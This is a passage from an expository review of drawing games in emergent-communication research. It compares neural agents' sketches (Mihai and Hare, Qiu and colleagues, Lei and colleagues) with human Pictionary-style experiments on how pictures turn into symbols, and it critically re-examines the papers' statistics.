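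Winning 70% of rounds in the random game also requires drawings that convey something about the particular photograph. A drawing that conveyed only "horse" would be enough to win every round of a class game but only about 10% of rounds in the random game, because around ten of the 100 photographs would show a horse.

### Rewarding likeness

When Mihai and Hare trained agents on the game loss alone, the drawings were tangles of lines that looked random. In the follow-up they call them "the visual equivalent of a hash code". A hash code is a short string, computed from a file, that identifies the file but doesn't show a reader what is in it. Step 1 of the argument therefore fails for agents trained only on the game, even though their vision network was trained on human labels.

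The perceptual loss is meant to repair this. A layer of VGG turns an image into a grid with a list of numbers at each position, and each number gives the strength of one visual feature there. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges and colours, later ones to larger shapes and parts of objects. The program passes the drawing S and the photograph P through VGG and compares them at five depths:

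L_perceptual = Σ_l (w_l / (H_l W_l)) Σ_h,w ‖Ŝ_l(h, w) − P̂_l(h, w)‖²

l is the layer, H_l and W_l are the height and width of its grid, and (h, w) is a position on the grid. The hats mean that the program has scaled each list so that its squares sum to 1. At every position, the program subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. It then averages these sums over each layer's grid and adds up the five averages, each multiplied by its layer's weight w_l.

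Suppose a layer had only two features, and at one position their strengths were (3, 4) in the drawing and (30, 40) in the photograph. Both lists scale to (0.6, 0.8), so the difference is 0. The scaling lets a thin line match a strong contour. If the photograph had (40, 30) instead, its scaled list would be (0.8, 0.6) and the position would contribute 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The most a position can contribute is 2, when the drawing and photograph have no features in common there.

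The sender then learns from the sum L_game + L_perceptual. The game loss moves the lines towards whatever helps the receiver, and the perceptual loss moves them towards making VGG respond to the drawing as it does to the photograph. In the random game, adding the perceptual loss lowered the success rate by about two points, less than the variation between training runs. The drawings then looked more like their objects, although Mihai and Hare say animals and birds remained hard to make out.

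How closely the drawings resemble the photographs also depends on the images the agents were trained on. Mihai and Hare trained agents on photographs of celebrities' faces and then tested them on STL-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The sender still drew faces. The receiver picked the target 15.8% of the time, or 30% with a variant of VGG that relies more on shape. Chance was 1%, so the face-like drawings carried some information about photographs they did not resemble.

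### Which resemblances people see

Step 2 has good support in general. Mihai and Hare cite brain-imaging studies in which photographs and line drawings of the same scene produced similar activity in visual areas. But two images can be alike in ways that people don't notice.

Mihai and Hare tested this by computing the perceptual loss from only one of the five layers at a time. With the first or second layer, the drawings were unrecognisable, although training had made them resemble the photographs in that layer's features. Recognisable structure appeared with the third, fourth and fifth layers. The agents' success rates in the random game hardly followed this pattern. They were 68.4%, 69.6%, 71.1%, 76.4% and 60.5% for layers one to five, so the fifth layer, which has the most abstract features, gave the lowest rate.

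In a second comparison, Mihai and Hare changed the vision network. Networks trained on ordinary photographs often identify objects by texture, such as fur, whereas people rely mostly on shape, and a line drawing has almost no texture. They therefore replaced VGG's parameters with a set trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose photographs were repainted so that texture is a poor clue to the object. On Caltech-101, a collection with 101 classes, the success rate was 78.5% with the usual parameters and 77.1% with the shape-based ones, but the shape-based parameters produced drawings that followed the outlines of objects more closely.

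The contrast was greatest with celebrities' faces. The two versions found the right face among 100 in 98.9% and 99.6% of cases. With the usual parameters, all the drawings had much the same structure and varied a little with the pose of the head. With the shape-based parameters, they also showed hairstyles, hats and glasses. Mihai and Hare judged these drawings by eye and did not test them on other people, so the gain in legibility is plausible but unmeasured.

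### Six people in the receiver's place

For the pilot study, Mihai and Hare recruited six people, who each played 150 games, 30 in each of five settings. In every game they saw a drawing and ten photographs and clicked the photograph they thought the drawing stood for, with no time limit. They were not told whether they were right. A second group of six played the same games but saw the correct answer after each choice. The trained receiver also chose from ten candidate photographs.

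| Game | Loss | Lines | Trained receiver | People | People, right class | People with feedback | With feedback, right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Game only | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Random | Game and perceptual | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| Random | Game and perceptual | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% | 42.8% | 52.2% |
| Class, different photographs | Game and perceptual | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
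| Class, different photographs | Game and perceptual | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

When the agents were trained with the game loss alone, people picked the right photograph no more often than chance (10%), while the trained receiver made no mistakes. Adding the perceptual loss raised people's accuracy to almost 40%, an improvement far too large to be luck. The trained receiver was right 93.3% of the time on these drawings.

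The study is small. The drawings in each setting came from a single training run, and the trained receiver's rates correspond to 30 games, so 93.3% means 28 right answers. When Mihai and Hare overlaid drawings from ten runs on other photographs, the drawings shared their main features but differed in the details. Drawings from another run might therefore have been somewhat easier or harder for people to read.

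Mihai and Hare conclude that people recognise the class better than the particular photograph, even in drawings made with the game loss alone, but their results don't support this for the game-loss drawings. In the random game, the other nine photographs sometimes show the same kind of thing as the target, so a person who clicks at random picks the right class about 19% of the time. People scored 15.0% on those drawings, slightly below chance. With the perceptual loss they scored 55.6%, well above chance, so they did recognise many of the classes.

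People seem to have recognised little in the drawings besides the class. Someone who always recognised the class and then guessed among the photographs showing it would pick the right one in about 65% of these games. If people named the class correctly in 55.6% of games and then guessed in the same way, they would be right about 36% of the time, close to the 38.3% they achieved. The trained receiver scored well above 65%, so it must have used something besides the class. This is the gap in step 3. People can recognise a drawing's subject to some extent, but they mostly cannot read the part of the message that distinguishes one photograph of a horse from another.

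### Feedback and more lines

The second group could have learned the code as they played, much as a new receiver would. Mihai and Hare found a significant improvement, from 8.3% to 13.9%, only for drawings made with the game loss alone. They report a p-value below 0.0001, but the improvement is from 15 right answers out of 180 to 25. A standard comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, so luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. People also took longest on these drawings, mostly between one and two and a half minutes each. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that 30 games are probably too few for anyone to learn such a code.

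Mihai and Hare designed the class game with different photographs to encourage drawings of the class, and the drawings became more like one symbol for each class. But people picked the right class in only 23.9% of these games with 20 lines (chance 10%), compared with 55.6% in the random game (chance 19%). Agents can learn to communicate well using one drawing for every horse, even if it looks less like a horse to a newcomer. People who got feedback did better, at 32.2%, as one would expect if there were ten symbols to learn, but this difference could again be due to chance.

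These drawings also depended on the size of the networks. In the same game on Caltech-101, agents with much wider layers succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard agents. The wider networks drew one chair differently from another, although the game rewards them only for conveying the class. A sender with limited capacity seems more likely to draw a general sign for the class and leave out details that its partner doesn't need.

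Allowing more lines made little difference to the agents' success. In the random game they succeeded 73.4% of the time with 5 lines, 69.5% with 10, 69.6% with 20 and 69.2% with 50. Mihai and Hare found the drawings easier to recognise with more lines, because the sender could use short strokes instead of covering the whole object with long ones. Going from 20 to 50 lines raised people's success from 23.9% to 38.9% in the class game. In the random game, their success didn't change, and they recognised the class slightly less often.

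The results with dots were similar. Outlines of objects began to appear only as the number of dots rose and the agents' success fell. Describing 100 dots takes 200 numbers, the same as 50 lines, so lines need fewer numbers to draw something recognisable. With both dots and lines, the smallest number of marks was already enough for the agents to identify the target, and the extra marks helped only people viewing the drawings.

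### What the vision network contributes

Mihai and Hare describe the agents' training as self-supervised because the agents never receive a label in the random game. But the perceptual loss measures likeness using features from VGG, which was trained on human labels, so those labels influence the drawings indirectly. STL-10's ten classes also come from ImageNet, which VGG was trained on, so the network already had categories for the things that people in the pilot were trying to recognise.

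The agents need this network just to play the game. In one test, Mihai and Hare dropped the fifth layer from the comparison for both agents, and the success rate fell from 69.6% to 19.1%. When they also dropped the fourth, it fell to 1.0%, which is chance level. A perceptual loss that used only the third layer had worked well while the rest of VGG stayed in place, so the drop probably came from shortening the network the agents see with.

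Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, replaced VGG with the image network of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with their captions. They also tried a different loss for likeness, modelled on a drawing program called CLIPDraw:

L_clipdraw = −Σ_t cos(f(t(S)), f(P))

Here f is the list of numbers that the vision network's last layer produces for an image, and cos is the cosine similarity of two such lists. The program makes four copies of the drawing, randomly tilts, resizes and crops each one (t), and rewards the sender if every copy still matches the photograph. The match must therefore depend on features of the drawing that survive these changes. Without the changes, the loss did not produce drawings that looked like the photograph.

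Six people again judged 30 drawings for each version, with ten candidates:

| Vision network | Loss added to the game loss | Agents, 100 candidates | People, right photograph | People, right class | CLIP names the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | None | 75.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| VGG | Perceptual | 72.1% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 24.0% |
| VGG | CLIPDraw | 51.8% | 34.0% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
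| CLIP | None | 69.8% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP | Perceptual | 63.4% | 45.3% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
| CLIP | CLIPDraw | 61.1% | 62.7% | 83.3% | 96.6% |

The two rows with no added loss are the clearest evidence that a vision network trained on people's labels or captions is not enough, because the drawings were illegible with either kind of network until training rewarded likeness. The other rows show that the choice of network still matters when likeness is rewarded. With the same CLIPDraw loss, people matched drawings to the right photograph 34.0% of the time when the network was VGG and 62.7% when it was CLIP. Mihai and Hare attribute the improvement to CLIP's better representation of images, but they had also widened the part of the sender that chooses the lines, which they say improved the drawings considerably. The table can't separate the effects of these two changes.

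The agents also did worse at the game when their drawings were pushed toward likeness. With CLIP, success in the full game was almost nine points lower with the most legible drawings, and with VGG the CLIPDraw loss lowered success by 24 points.

The last column shows CLIP's scores as a stand-in for a human judge. Mihai and Hare gave CLIP each drawing and the names of the ten classes, in phrases such as "a drawing of a ...", and recorded which name matched best. CLIP chose the right class for over 96% of the drawings made with its own network, while people were right 63.3% of the time on one set of these and 83.3% on the other. For drawings made with VGG and the perceptual loss, CLIP was right only 24.0% of the time, while people were right in 55.6% of games. The tasks differ, since people chose among photographs, but CLIP's scores also rank the two VGG sets in the opposite order from people's.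 As Mihai and Hare warn, a network is a poor judge of drawings by agents it helped to train.

The missing experiment is one with a vision network trained without labels or captions. In 2021, Mihai and Hare planned to try such a network to find out whether ImageNet's labels were responsible for the recognisable drawings, and Mihai still listed it as a next step in 2022. The nearest evidence is from Kim, whose agents learned to see from scratch and had no perceptual loss. Kim still found their drawings highly abstract after changes in training made them look more like the photographs, and did not test them on other people. So far, every drawing in these games that people have demonstrably been able to read has depended on both a network trained with human labels or captions and a reward for likeness measured by that network.

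### A drawing of a dog that identifies a face

How a drawing looks can be completely unrelated to what it conveys to the receiver. This happened when Mihai and Hare replaced the perceptual loss with one that rewarded every drawing of a face for looking like the same picture of a dog.

Mihai reports that, with 100 candidates, the agents found the right face 69.2% of the time (chance 1%) when the dog loss had full weight. When it had a hundredth of that weight, they succeeded 98.9% of the time, close to the 99.6% they reached when training rewarded likeness to the face itself. Mihai and Hare think a person would have no chance of telling which celebrity such a drawing stood for.

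The dog loss is artificial, but even when a drawing does look like its object, a person may correctly see a horse while the receiver relies on something else, or on more than the horse. The lengths and positions of the lines could carry a private code on top of the likeness, and the trained receiver's lead over people suggests that something like this is happening. Mihai and Hare ask whether the extra information is meaningful detail about the photograph, a kind of hash code, or a mixture. They propose changing groups of strokes and observing the effect, the kind of intervention that Lowe and colleagues recommend for symbols, but neither the follow-up study nor the thesis includes this experiment.

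This makes a partly legible drawing riskier to rely on than a string of symbols. People know they don't understand symbol 5747, but they might take a recognisable horse for the whole message. The mismatch also occurs with large pretrained models, not only with small networks trained from scratch. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Heart Means Recursion* that the images that work best between such models are often less legible to people.

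### Answering questions from a sketch

Picking one of ten photographs tests only one use of a drawing. *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the receiver answer a question about a scene, such as what the people in the background are doing. Only the sender sees the photograph, and only the receiver sees the question. After the first sketch, the receiver can send back boxes marking the areas that matter for its question, and the sender adds detail there. A second round improved the answers, and a third added little.

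This sender produces a whole sketch at once instead of placing strokes. Its network is built partly on an existing photo-to-sketch program, and it can keep only a limited number of dark pixels. The researchers left out questions that mention colour, about 15% of the total, because a sketch could not show the answers.

Lei and colleagues trained three versions of the system. One learned only to get the answers right, one only to produce sketches close to those of the existing sketching program, with CLIP measuring the closeness, and one to do both. They then asked 12 people to rate sketches from all three side by side, using 3,000 sets, on a scale from 0 (fully understandable) to 1 (not understandable at all):

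| Training | People's rating | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.182 |
| Likeness only | 0.478 | 0.119 |

People understood practically nothing in the sketches from the version trained only for answers, which had no pressure towards likeness. Mihai and Hare's game loss gave the same result in a different task and with a different kind of drawing. Lei and colleagues call the sketches from the other two versions interpretable, but a rating of 0.600 is closer to "not understandable" than to "understandable". The versions rank in the same order by CLIP distance and by people's ratings, which Lei and colleagues take as support for using CLIP distance in place of people. But CLIP distance exaggerates the gain from adding the likeness loss, which cut the distance by 80% and improved people's ratings by 40%. Two of the versions had also been trained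 to lower that distance.

Ratings record an impression of understanding, so a second test is more telling. Ten people took the receiver's place and answered questions about 300 photographs from the sketches:

| Kind of question | People | Trained receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 66.2% | 70% |
| Number | 39.7% | 26% |
| Other | 28.6% | 38% |

People were better than the trained receiver at questions about numbers and worse at the rest, but the gap was much narrower than in Mihai and Hare's games. Part of the reason may be that the sketches started from a program designed to draw the way people do. The trained receiver was also weaker here, because its task was harder than picking a photograph. It's unclear how much of people's 66.2% came from the sketches, since Lei and colleagues report no scores for people who saw only the question. Guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions if both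 answers are equally common, and many questions about everyday scenes have a likely answer that people can guess without a picture.

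## How drawings turn from pictures into symbols

In drawing games, neural networks have to be pushed to draw things that look like their subjects, whereas people start with a likeness and then drop much of it. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* (Fay and Ellison, 2013) shows how one pair of players first drew a theatre with a stage, curtains, actors and an audience, but by the sixth round drew only a line and two circles. Qiu and colleagues built their drawing game to find out whether neural networks' drawings would change in the same way.

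### Icons, symbols and the cases in between

Sulik (2018), in *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals during symbolisation*, counts a sign as iconic if it shares perceptual properties with its object, and as symbolic if it lacks any such link or if people interpret it partly through convention or habit. The first condition for a symbol depends on the mark's form, and the second on how readers get from the mark to its meaning. A mark can therefore still resemble its object long after readers have stopped needing the resemblance to interpret it.

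The rooster that shrinks to its crown is an example of this. A partner who watched the head and body disappear over many rounds can recognize the crown from memory. A stranger might still pick the rooster when the distractors are a cup, a rabbit and a sheep, because none of them has a jagged crest. Without those distractors, the same line could be a saw or a range of hills. The drawing is therefore symbolic for the partner, and how iconic it is for the stranger depends on the distractors.

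The history of writing has older examples of pictures becoming symbols. *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, by Fay, Garrod and colleagues, traces the characters for "woman" and "gate", which came into Japanese from Chinese, from early pictures to their modern forms. Writers simplified them to write faster. Someone who knows that 門 means "gate" can see two door panels in it, but few people could guess the meaning from the shape. Readers of Japanese learn it the same way they learn characters that never looked like anything, so it works as a symbol even though part of the picture remains.

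A drawing can also look like something other than what it stands for. Two of Sulik's participants who had to draw the actor Harrison Ford drew a man with a hat and a whip. The drawings look like Indiana Jones, one of Ford's roles, and the receiver needs to know about films to get from the character to the actor. Sulik had nine pairs of students play such a game repeatedly and asked the receiver after each guess how strong an "Aha!" feeling came with it, which psychologists use as a sign of insight. The feeling weakened over the rounds. The drawing's familiarity helped predict this, but its iconicity and visual complexity did not. Part of the change from icon to symbol therefore seems to happen in the receiver, even if the drawing stays the same.

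Fay, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *How to Create Shared Symbols*, treat icons and symbols as two ends of a scale along which a sign can move. An experimenter can place a drawing on this scale by showing it to people who took no part in the exchange. The drawing's form is enough to convey its meaning if these outsiders understand it as well as the partner does, but if they do no better than chance, its meaning comes only from the partners' shared history.

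### Sixteen words on a whiteboard

In 2007 the psychologist Simon Garrod and colleagues published an experiment based on the party game Pictionary. Two people had a list that included easily confused items, such as "theatre" and "drama". One drew the items on a shared whiteboard, without speaking or using letters or numbers, and the other guessed. They then swapped roles and played again with the same items, for six rounds in all. According to Fay and colleagues (2018), over the rounds guessing improved, the drawings became simpler, and the two players' drawings became more alike. Outsiders who saw only the drawings guessed less well than the partners. They did worse on drawings from rounds four to six than on earlier ones, though still better than chance.

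Garrod and colleagues described the change from pictures to symbols as a shift in where the information lies. Early on, the receiver relies on what is visible in the drawing, and later on memory of previous rounds.

The paper with the kanji examples gives figures for an earlier experiment by Fay and colleagues with nearly the same design. In each game the sender had to convey 12 of 16 concepts. Twelve pairs worked side by side, and 16 pairs exchanged finished drawings across a visual barrier. Another 12 people drew alone, for a partner who would supposedly see the drawings later. Partners identified 81% of the drawings in the first game and 95% in the fifth. Sixteen outsiders, who chose from all 16 concepts (chance 6%), identified 70% of the early drawings and 68% of the late ones.

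Outsiders found late drawings harder only when the pairs who made them had worked side by side. Their average success rate on late drawings was still more than ten times chance, so most drawings were still largely iconic after five games.

The researchers measured a drawing's complexity by squaring the length of its outline and dividing by the area of ink. A thin line of length L and width w has an outline about 2L long and covers an area of Lw, so its score is about 4L/w. For drawings made with the same pen, the score is therefore roughly proportional to the total length of line. The score fell over the games for both kinds of pairs, and fell most for those who worked side by side. It rose for people who drew alone, so practice by itself does not make drawings simpler.

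Fay, Garrod and colleagues (2010) moved from pairs to small communities. In four groups of eight people, each person played six games with one partner, then six with the next, until everyone had played with all seven others. Another 16 pairs played 42 games without changing partners. The communities' drawings became as effective and efficient as those of the pairs. Members of one community first drew "museum" as people looking at an exhibit, a painting on a wall, a building with a dinosaur, or a building with a bone beside it. With their last partners, nearly everyone drew a simple bone.

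Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, sorted all 3,584 drawings from the four communities into types. The average number of types a community used for a concept fell from 4.19 with the first partner to 1.64 with the last. Each community ended up with its own set, as one would expect if several codes work equally well. But random copying could not account for the spread of drawings within a community in 72% of the 64 cases (16 concepts in each of four communities). In the best-fitting model, people kept their own drawing until they met a better one.

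The better drawing often kept some likeness. Fay and Ellison asked 78 new people to pick the meaning of the first and last drawings from 20 concepts (chance 5%). People identified the last drawings less accurately than the first, but the drop was smaller for drawings from communities than for drawings from pairs. To a newcomer, a bone is a better clue to "museum" than a line and two circles are to "theatre".

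### What interaction adds

The results from people who drew alone suggest that feedback from a partner drives the simplification. This is supported by an experiment with chains of people, in which each person saw the previous person's finished drawings and then drew for the next, without any interaction. *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?* reports that these drawings did not become systematically simpler or more symbolic, whereas drawings do when partners interact.

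The results in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* (Caldwell and Smith, 2012) imply that drawings may become simpler only among people who know the original picture and helped to simplify it. Caldwell and Smith point out that this fits badly with the idea that symbols arise as one generation of learners passes them to the next.

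However, these comparisons are flawed because people who interacted both drew and guessed, while people in the comparison groups did only one or the other and may have paid less attention. When Fay and colleagues corrected for this in 2018, people who could only observe a partner's drawings still developed simpler, more successful and more similar ones, so simplification does not depend entirely on interaction. Those who could interact directly did best. In a second experiment, copying each other's drawings mainly made communication more successful, while feedback during the drawing mainly made the signs more efficient.

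### Eight drawings of the same chair

A concept like "drama" has no fixed appearance, so these studies could not measure exactly how much of an object's look a drawing kept. *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning* (Hawkins, Sano and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of chairs instead. Both members of a pair saw four similar chairs. The sender had up to 30 seconds to draw the target, and the receiver could click on a chair at any time. Both then learned whether the choice was right and earned a bonus for quick, correct answers. Each pair drew four chairs eight times each and four others only twice, at the beginning and the end.

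The 69 pairs succeeded 76% of the time on the first drawing of a repeated chair and 90% on the last, where chance was 25%. The average time per answer fell from 12.2 to 6.8 seconds, and senders used fewer strokes. Part of the improvement was general practice, since success also rose by 7.1 points on the chairs drawn only twice, compared with 14.5 points on the repeated chairs.

To find out what the shared history contributed, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 223 new people to identify the finished drawings. One group saw all the drawings from a single pair in their original order. The other saw a mixture from ten pairs, with each drawing at about its original point in the sequence. Success rose by 15.8 points in the group that followed one pair and by 5.6 points in the other. The two groups had equal practice, so the difference comes from knowing the same sender's earlier drawings. Drawings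 of the same chair by different pairs also became less alike over time, as measured with features from a VGG network.

Hawkins and colleagues used 65 more pairs to test whether the drawings were becoming arbitrary marks. They asked 117 people to paint over the parts of each chair that set it apart from the others, and 443 people to mark which part of the chair each stroke showed. As the repeated drawings lost strokes, the remaining strokes covered more of the distinctive parts. A sender might leave out a seat that all four chairs share and keep an unusual backrest. The researchers conclude that resemblance still limits which conventions people form, contrary to earlier suggestions that drawings become increasingly arbitrary.

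That second experiment also let the sender decide when a drawing was finished, by pressing a button to show it. In the first, the receiver could interrupt, so drawings might have become shorter only because receivers answered sooner. The main results held in the second, but they still come from one kind of object, and eight drawings are very few compared with the number made as a writing system develops.

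### When waiting pays

Qiu and colleagues gave their networks a similar incentive to be brief. The receiver has at most seven steps to pick one of its three photographs. If it picks at step t, both players get γ^t for a right answer and −γ^t for a wrong one, with γ = 0.85. Waiting earns no reward itself, but it shrinks both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose the receiver would be right with probability p if it answered now. The average reward is then

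γ^t p − γ^t (1 − p) = γ^t (2p − 1)

If it waits one step and would then be right with probability q, the average is γ^(t+1) (2q − 1). Waiting is better if

0.85 (2q − 1) > 2p − 1

At p = 0.8, the right side is 0.6, so 2q − 1 must exceed 0.6/0.85 = 0.706, and q must exceed 85.3%. Five more strokes are worth waiting for only if they would raise the success rate by more than about five points. The same calculation for other starting points, with one or two more steps, gives:

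| Success rate if the receiver answers now | Rate needed after one more step | Rate needed after two more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (guessing) | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 61.8% | 63.8% |
| 80% | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| 90% | 97.1% | impossible |
| over 92.5% | impossible | impossible |

Below 50% confidence, the receiver expects to lose, so it should wait even if the extra strokes tell it nothing. Above 92.5%, even certainty at the next step would not make up for the delay. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, a receiver at 80% would have to expect more than 94.1% at the next step to justify waiting, so the penalty for mistakes makes waiting more worthwhile. The sender gains by drawing the most useful strokes first, so that the receiver passes these thresholds early.

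### One value for two players

The networks do not work out these thresholds. They learn from an estimate of the reward that is still to come, which Qiu and colleagues calculate for both players together:

V(X_t) = E[r_t + γ δ(a_t) V_λ(X_(t+1))]

X_t is everything either player can see at step t: the sender's photograph, the receiver's photographs, and the previous and current canvas. The reward for an answer at this step is r_t. The term δ(a_t) is 1 if the receiver waits and 0 if it answers, so future rewards count only if the game continues. V_λ estimates the value of continuing by combining the rewards that followed in the simulated game with a trained network's prediction. E is the average over the players' possible actions.

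Suppose the receiver picks the target with probability 50%, picks a wrong photograph with probability 20% and waits with probability 30%, and the value of continuing is 0.6. Then V = 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.453. If a slightly different stroke moves ten percentage points from waiting to the target, V rises to 0.502, so training changes the stroke in that direction. Since the players always get the same reward, one value is enough for both, and neither needs to model what its partner expects.

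Qiu and colleagues also wanted to know why the drawings became shorter. Agents might stop early because they had learned to do without the extra strokes, or because they had never learned to use them. Throughout training, the researchers tested the receiver on drawings cut off after one, three, five or seven steps. The success rate on three-step drawings rose first, and the one-step rate later caught up without overtaking it. When agents were trained with REINFORCE, the one-step rate overtook the three-step rate, which suggests that those agents avoided long drawings because they could not use them well.

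### Five versions of the game

The photographs came from 40 classes of Sketchy, which the researchers chose because their sketching network drew them satisfactorily. They trained on 30 classes, with ten photographs of each, and tested on new photographs of those classes and on the ten other classes. Changing one part of the game at a time gave these success rates, averaged over five runs, with the average number of steps in brackets:

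| Version | Trained photographs | New photographs, trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete game | 98.07% (1.03) | 70.37% (2.36) | 39.40% (3.76) |
| Receiver must wait for all seven steps | 86.27% (7) | 67.93% (7) | 38.40% (7) |
| Sender does not learn | 99.60% (2.41) | 71.80% (3.83) | 45.40% (4.75) |
| Only one step of drawing | 22.87% (1) | 14.07% (1) | 9.60% (1) |
| Sender does not learn, and receiver must wait | 99.47% (7) | 76.80% (7) | 48.00% (7) |

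In the complete game, the players end up using a single step, or about five strokes, for almost every trained photograph. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the shortening that people show, and the average length does rise at first and then fall. But most of the shortening doesn't require a new way of drawing, since even with a frozen sender, the receiver learns to answer after 2.41 steps instead of seven. The sender's learning accounts for the remaining drop to 1.03. Hawkins and colleagues removed this confusion between the receiver's and the sender's contributions from their second experiment by letting the sender decide when to stop.

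The one-step version fails even though five strokes are enough in the complete game, so the problem must lie in learning. Players who start with longer drawings can find out which strokes matter and drop the others, but players with one step never see longer drawings. Success rates below one in three also suggest that the receiver often chose to wait when no further step was coming, which counts as a failure.

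Chance for the success rates on new classes is about 33.3%, not the 25% that Qiu and colleagues give. In their game, the receiver sees three photographs, and its fourth option is to wait. If it chose among the four options at random at every step, it would almost always have picked a photograph by the seventh step, and it would be right a third of the time. The complete game's 39.40% is therefore only six points above chance.

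The spread between runs is nearly as large. The paper prints it as 0.05 beside a percentage, but this must be a fraction, meaning five percentage points, since luck alone would make a test of 100 games vary by about that much. With three candidates, a success rate of 39.40% means the receiver gains only about 0.01 of a possible 1.58 bits. The frozen senders do somewhat better, at 45.40% and 48.00%.

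For unfamiliar classes the players use longer drawings, 3.76 steps instead of 1.03. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the players return to iconic communication when they have no convention, as people do. But the frozen sender's drawings also get longer, from 2.41 to 4.75 steps, which weakens this claim because that sender has no new conventions to abandon. A simpler explanation is that an unfamiliar drawing matches none of the photographs well, so the receiver waits. The extra strokes barely help, and at 39.40% accuracy, answering loses reward on average.

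### Measuring pictures and symbols

Qiu and colleagues define and measure three properties of drawings. One is iconicity, which a drawing has if it lies close to its photograph in the embeddings of a general-purpose vision system. They measure it by the success rate on new photographs and new classes. On new photographs, the complete game scores 70.37% and the version where the drawings cannot change scores 76.80%, so by this measure the complete game makes drawings somewhat less iconic. However, the receiver has learned from play how to match drawings with photographs, so a higher score may come from a better-trained receiver. Since no people took part either, the figures are weak evidence of whether the drawings would look like anything to a person.

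Symbolicity here means that drawings of different classes are consistently easy to separate. The researchers tested this by training the last layer of a VGG network to sort the final drawings into the 30 classes, using 210 drawings for training and 90 for testing. The classifier did best on drawings from the complete game, which it sorted more accurately than the photographs themselves.

This is good evidence that the sender draws each class consistently, but consistency does not make a sign symbolic. Careful outlines of animals in a fixed pose would also be easy to separate, yet they would be icons. The photographs get a score too, although a photograph of a rabbit is not a symbol of a rabbit. A test closer to the usual meaning of "symbolic" would compare how well the partner and newcomers understand the drawings, as the human studies did. The classifier can't stand in for a newcomer seeing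 a drawing for the first time, because it first trains on 210 labelled examples.

The third property, semanticity, is meant to show whether similar things have similar drawings. The researchers measured how far apart the classes' names are in word2vec, which gives each word a list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. They then measured the distances between the drawings in the classifier's embeddings and correlated the two sets of distances:

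| Version | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sender does not learn, and receiver must wait | 0.55 |
| Complete game | 0.43 |
| Receiver must wait for all seven steps | 0.41 |
| Sender does not learn | 0.36 |
| Only one step of drawing | 0.31 |

The complete game preserved meaning less well than the drawings that had not evolved, with a correlation of 0.43 against 0.55, although Qiu and colleagues conclude the opposite in the text and on a poster. The complete game does rank first among the other four versions, but it leads the version with seven fixed steps by only 0.02, and that version varied by 0.13 between runs. Even players who failed at the game reached 0.31, so a good part of the correlation must come from the pretrained networks. In one respect, the lower correlation fits the human studies better than the paper's conclusion does. If drawings lose some of their likeness as they turn into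 conventions, drawings of similar animals should also become less alike.

### How far the networks resemble people

The drawings are the most persuasive part of the comparison. Over training, the sender came to emphasise a giraffe's neck, and in one case drew a long upright stroke although the giraffe in the photograph had lowered its head. That stroke shows what giraffes are like in general, as a conventional sign would. The sender also came to draw deer as antlers, horses as three upright lines and pigs as a single line on the right, and it gave all the cows a horn-like shape on the left. The antlers are comparable to the parts that people keep when they simplify a drawing of a chair. The pig's line is much harder to recognise as part of a pig, and it may be closer to an arbitrary mark than anything in Hawkins's experiment.

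Qiu and colleagues picked out these features by eye, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had hundreds of people mark the distinctive parts and the strokes that showed them. The published measures also do not compare drawings across the five runs, so it is unclear whether different pairs of networks develop different dialects, as communities of people do. The people needed six to eight rounds with a familiar item, while the networks played about 1.9 million games.

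The networks and Hawkins's players were under partly similar pressure to be brief, since the networks lose reward with every step and the players earned a bonus for speed. But people bring a lifetime of looking at things and drawing them to the game, while the networks' sender had practised on people's sketches beforehand and works from a finished sketch that a ready-made program makes of the photograph. The researchers regard this reliance on a finished sketch as a limitation. The game cannot show why communication should begin with pictures, because the training before the game had already made the sender start with them.

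The game shows only that, given a sender that draws like a person and a reward that shrinks with time, two networks can learn to replace full sketches with short, consistent marks, some of which keep a distinctive part of the sketch. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Writing Systems*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) object more generally that most computational studies of early writing use methods too unlike natural ones for clear analogies with human thought. Signs in their own Signification Game also drift towards symbols. Agents trained on the game loss alone, such as Mihai and Hare's, start with no pictures to simplify.

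## How a first drawing can be understood

People who play a drawing game for the first time usually recognise most of each other's drawings, even without shared conventions. Networks don't reliably do this. A network that has learned to recognise photographs of palm trees may respond to a drawing of one in three crooked lines as if it showed a spider, so the drawing doesn't help it pick the tree. Qiu and colleagues addressed this by first training their sender on people's sketches, and Mihai and Hare by letting the receiver's gradient shape the drawings. Spiegel and colleagues looked for a way to start without sketch training or the receiver's gradient, since the inventors of writing had no access to each other's brains.

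### Learning to act before learning to read

In their Signification Game, each agent first trains alone on real images. It sees one image at a time, chooses an action, and earns a reward if the action suits what the image shows, such as running away from a snake. In practice this is image classification, with one action for each class. Once the agents stop improving, the program gradually replaces some of the images with drawings by other agents.

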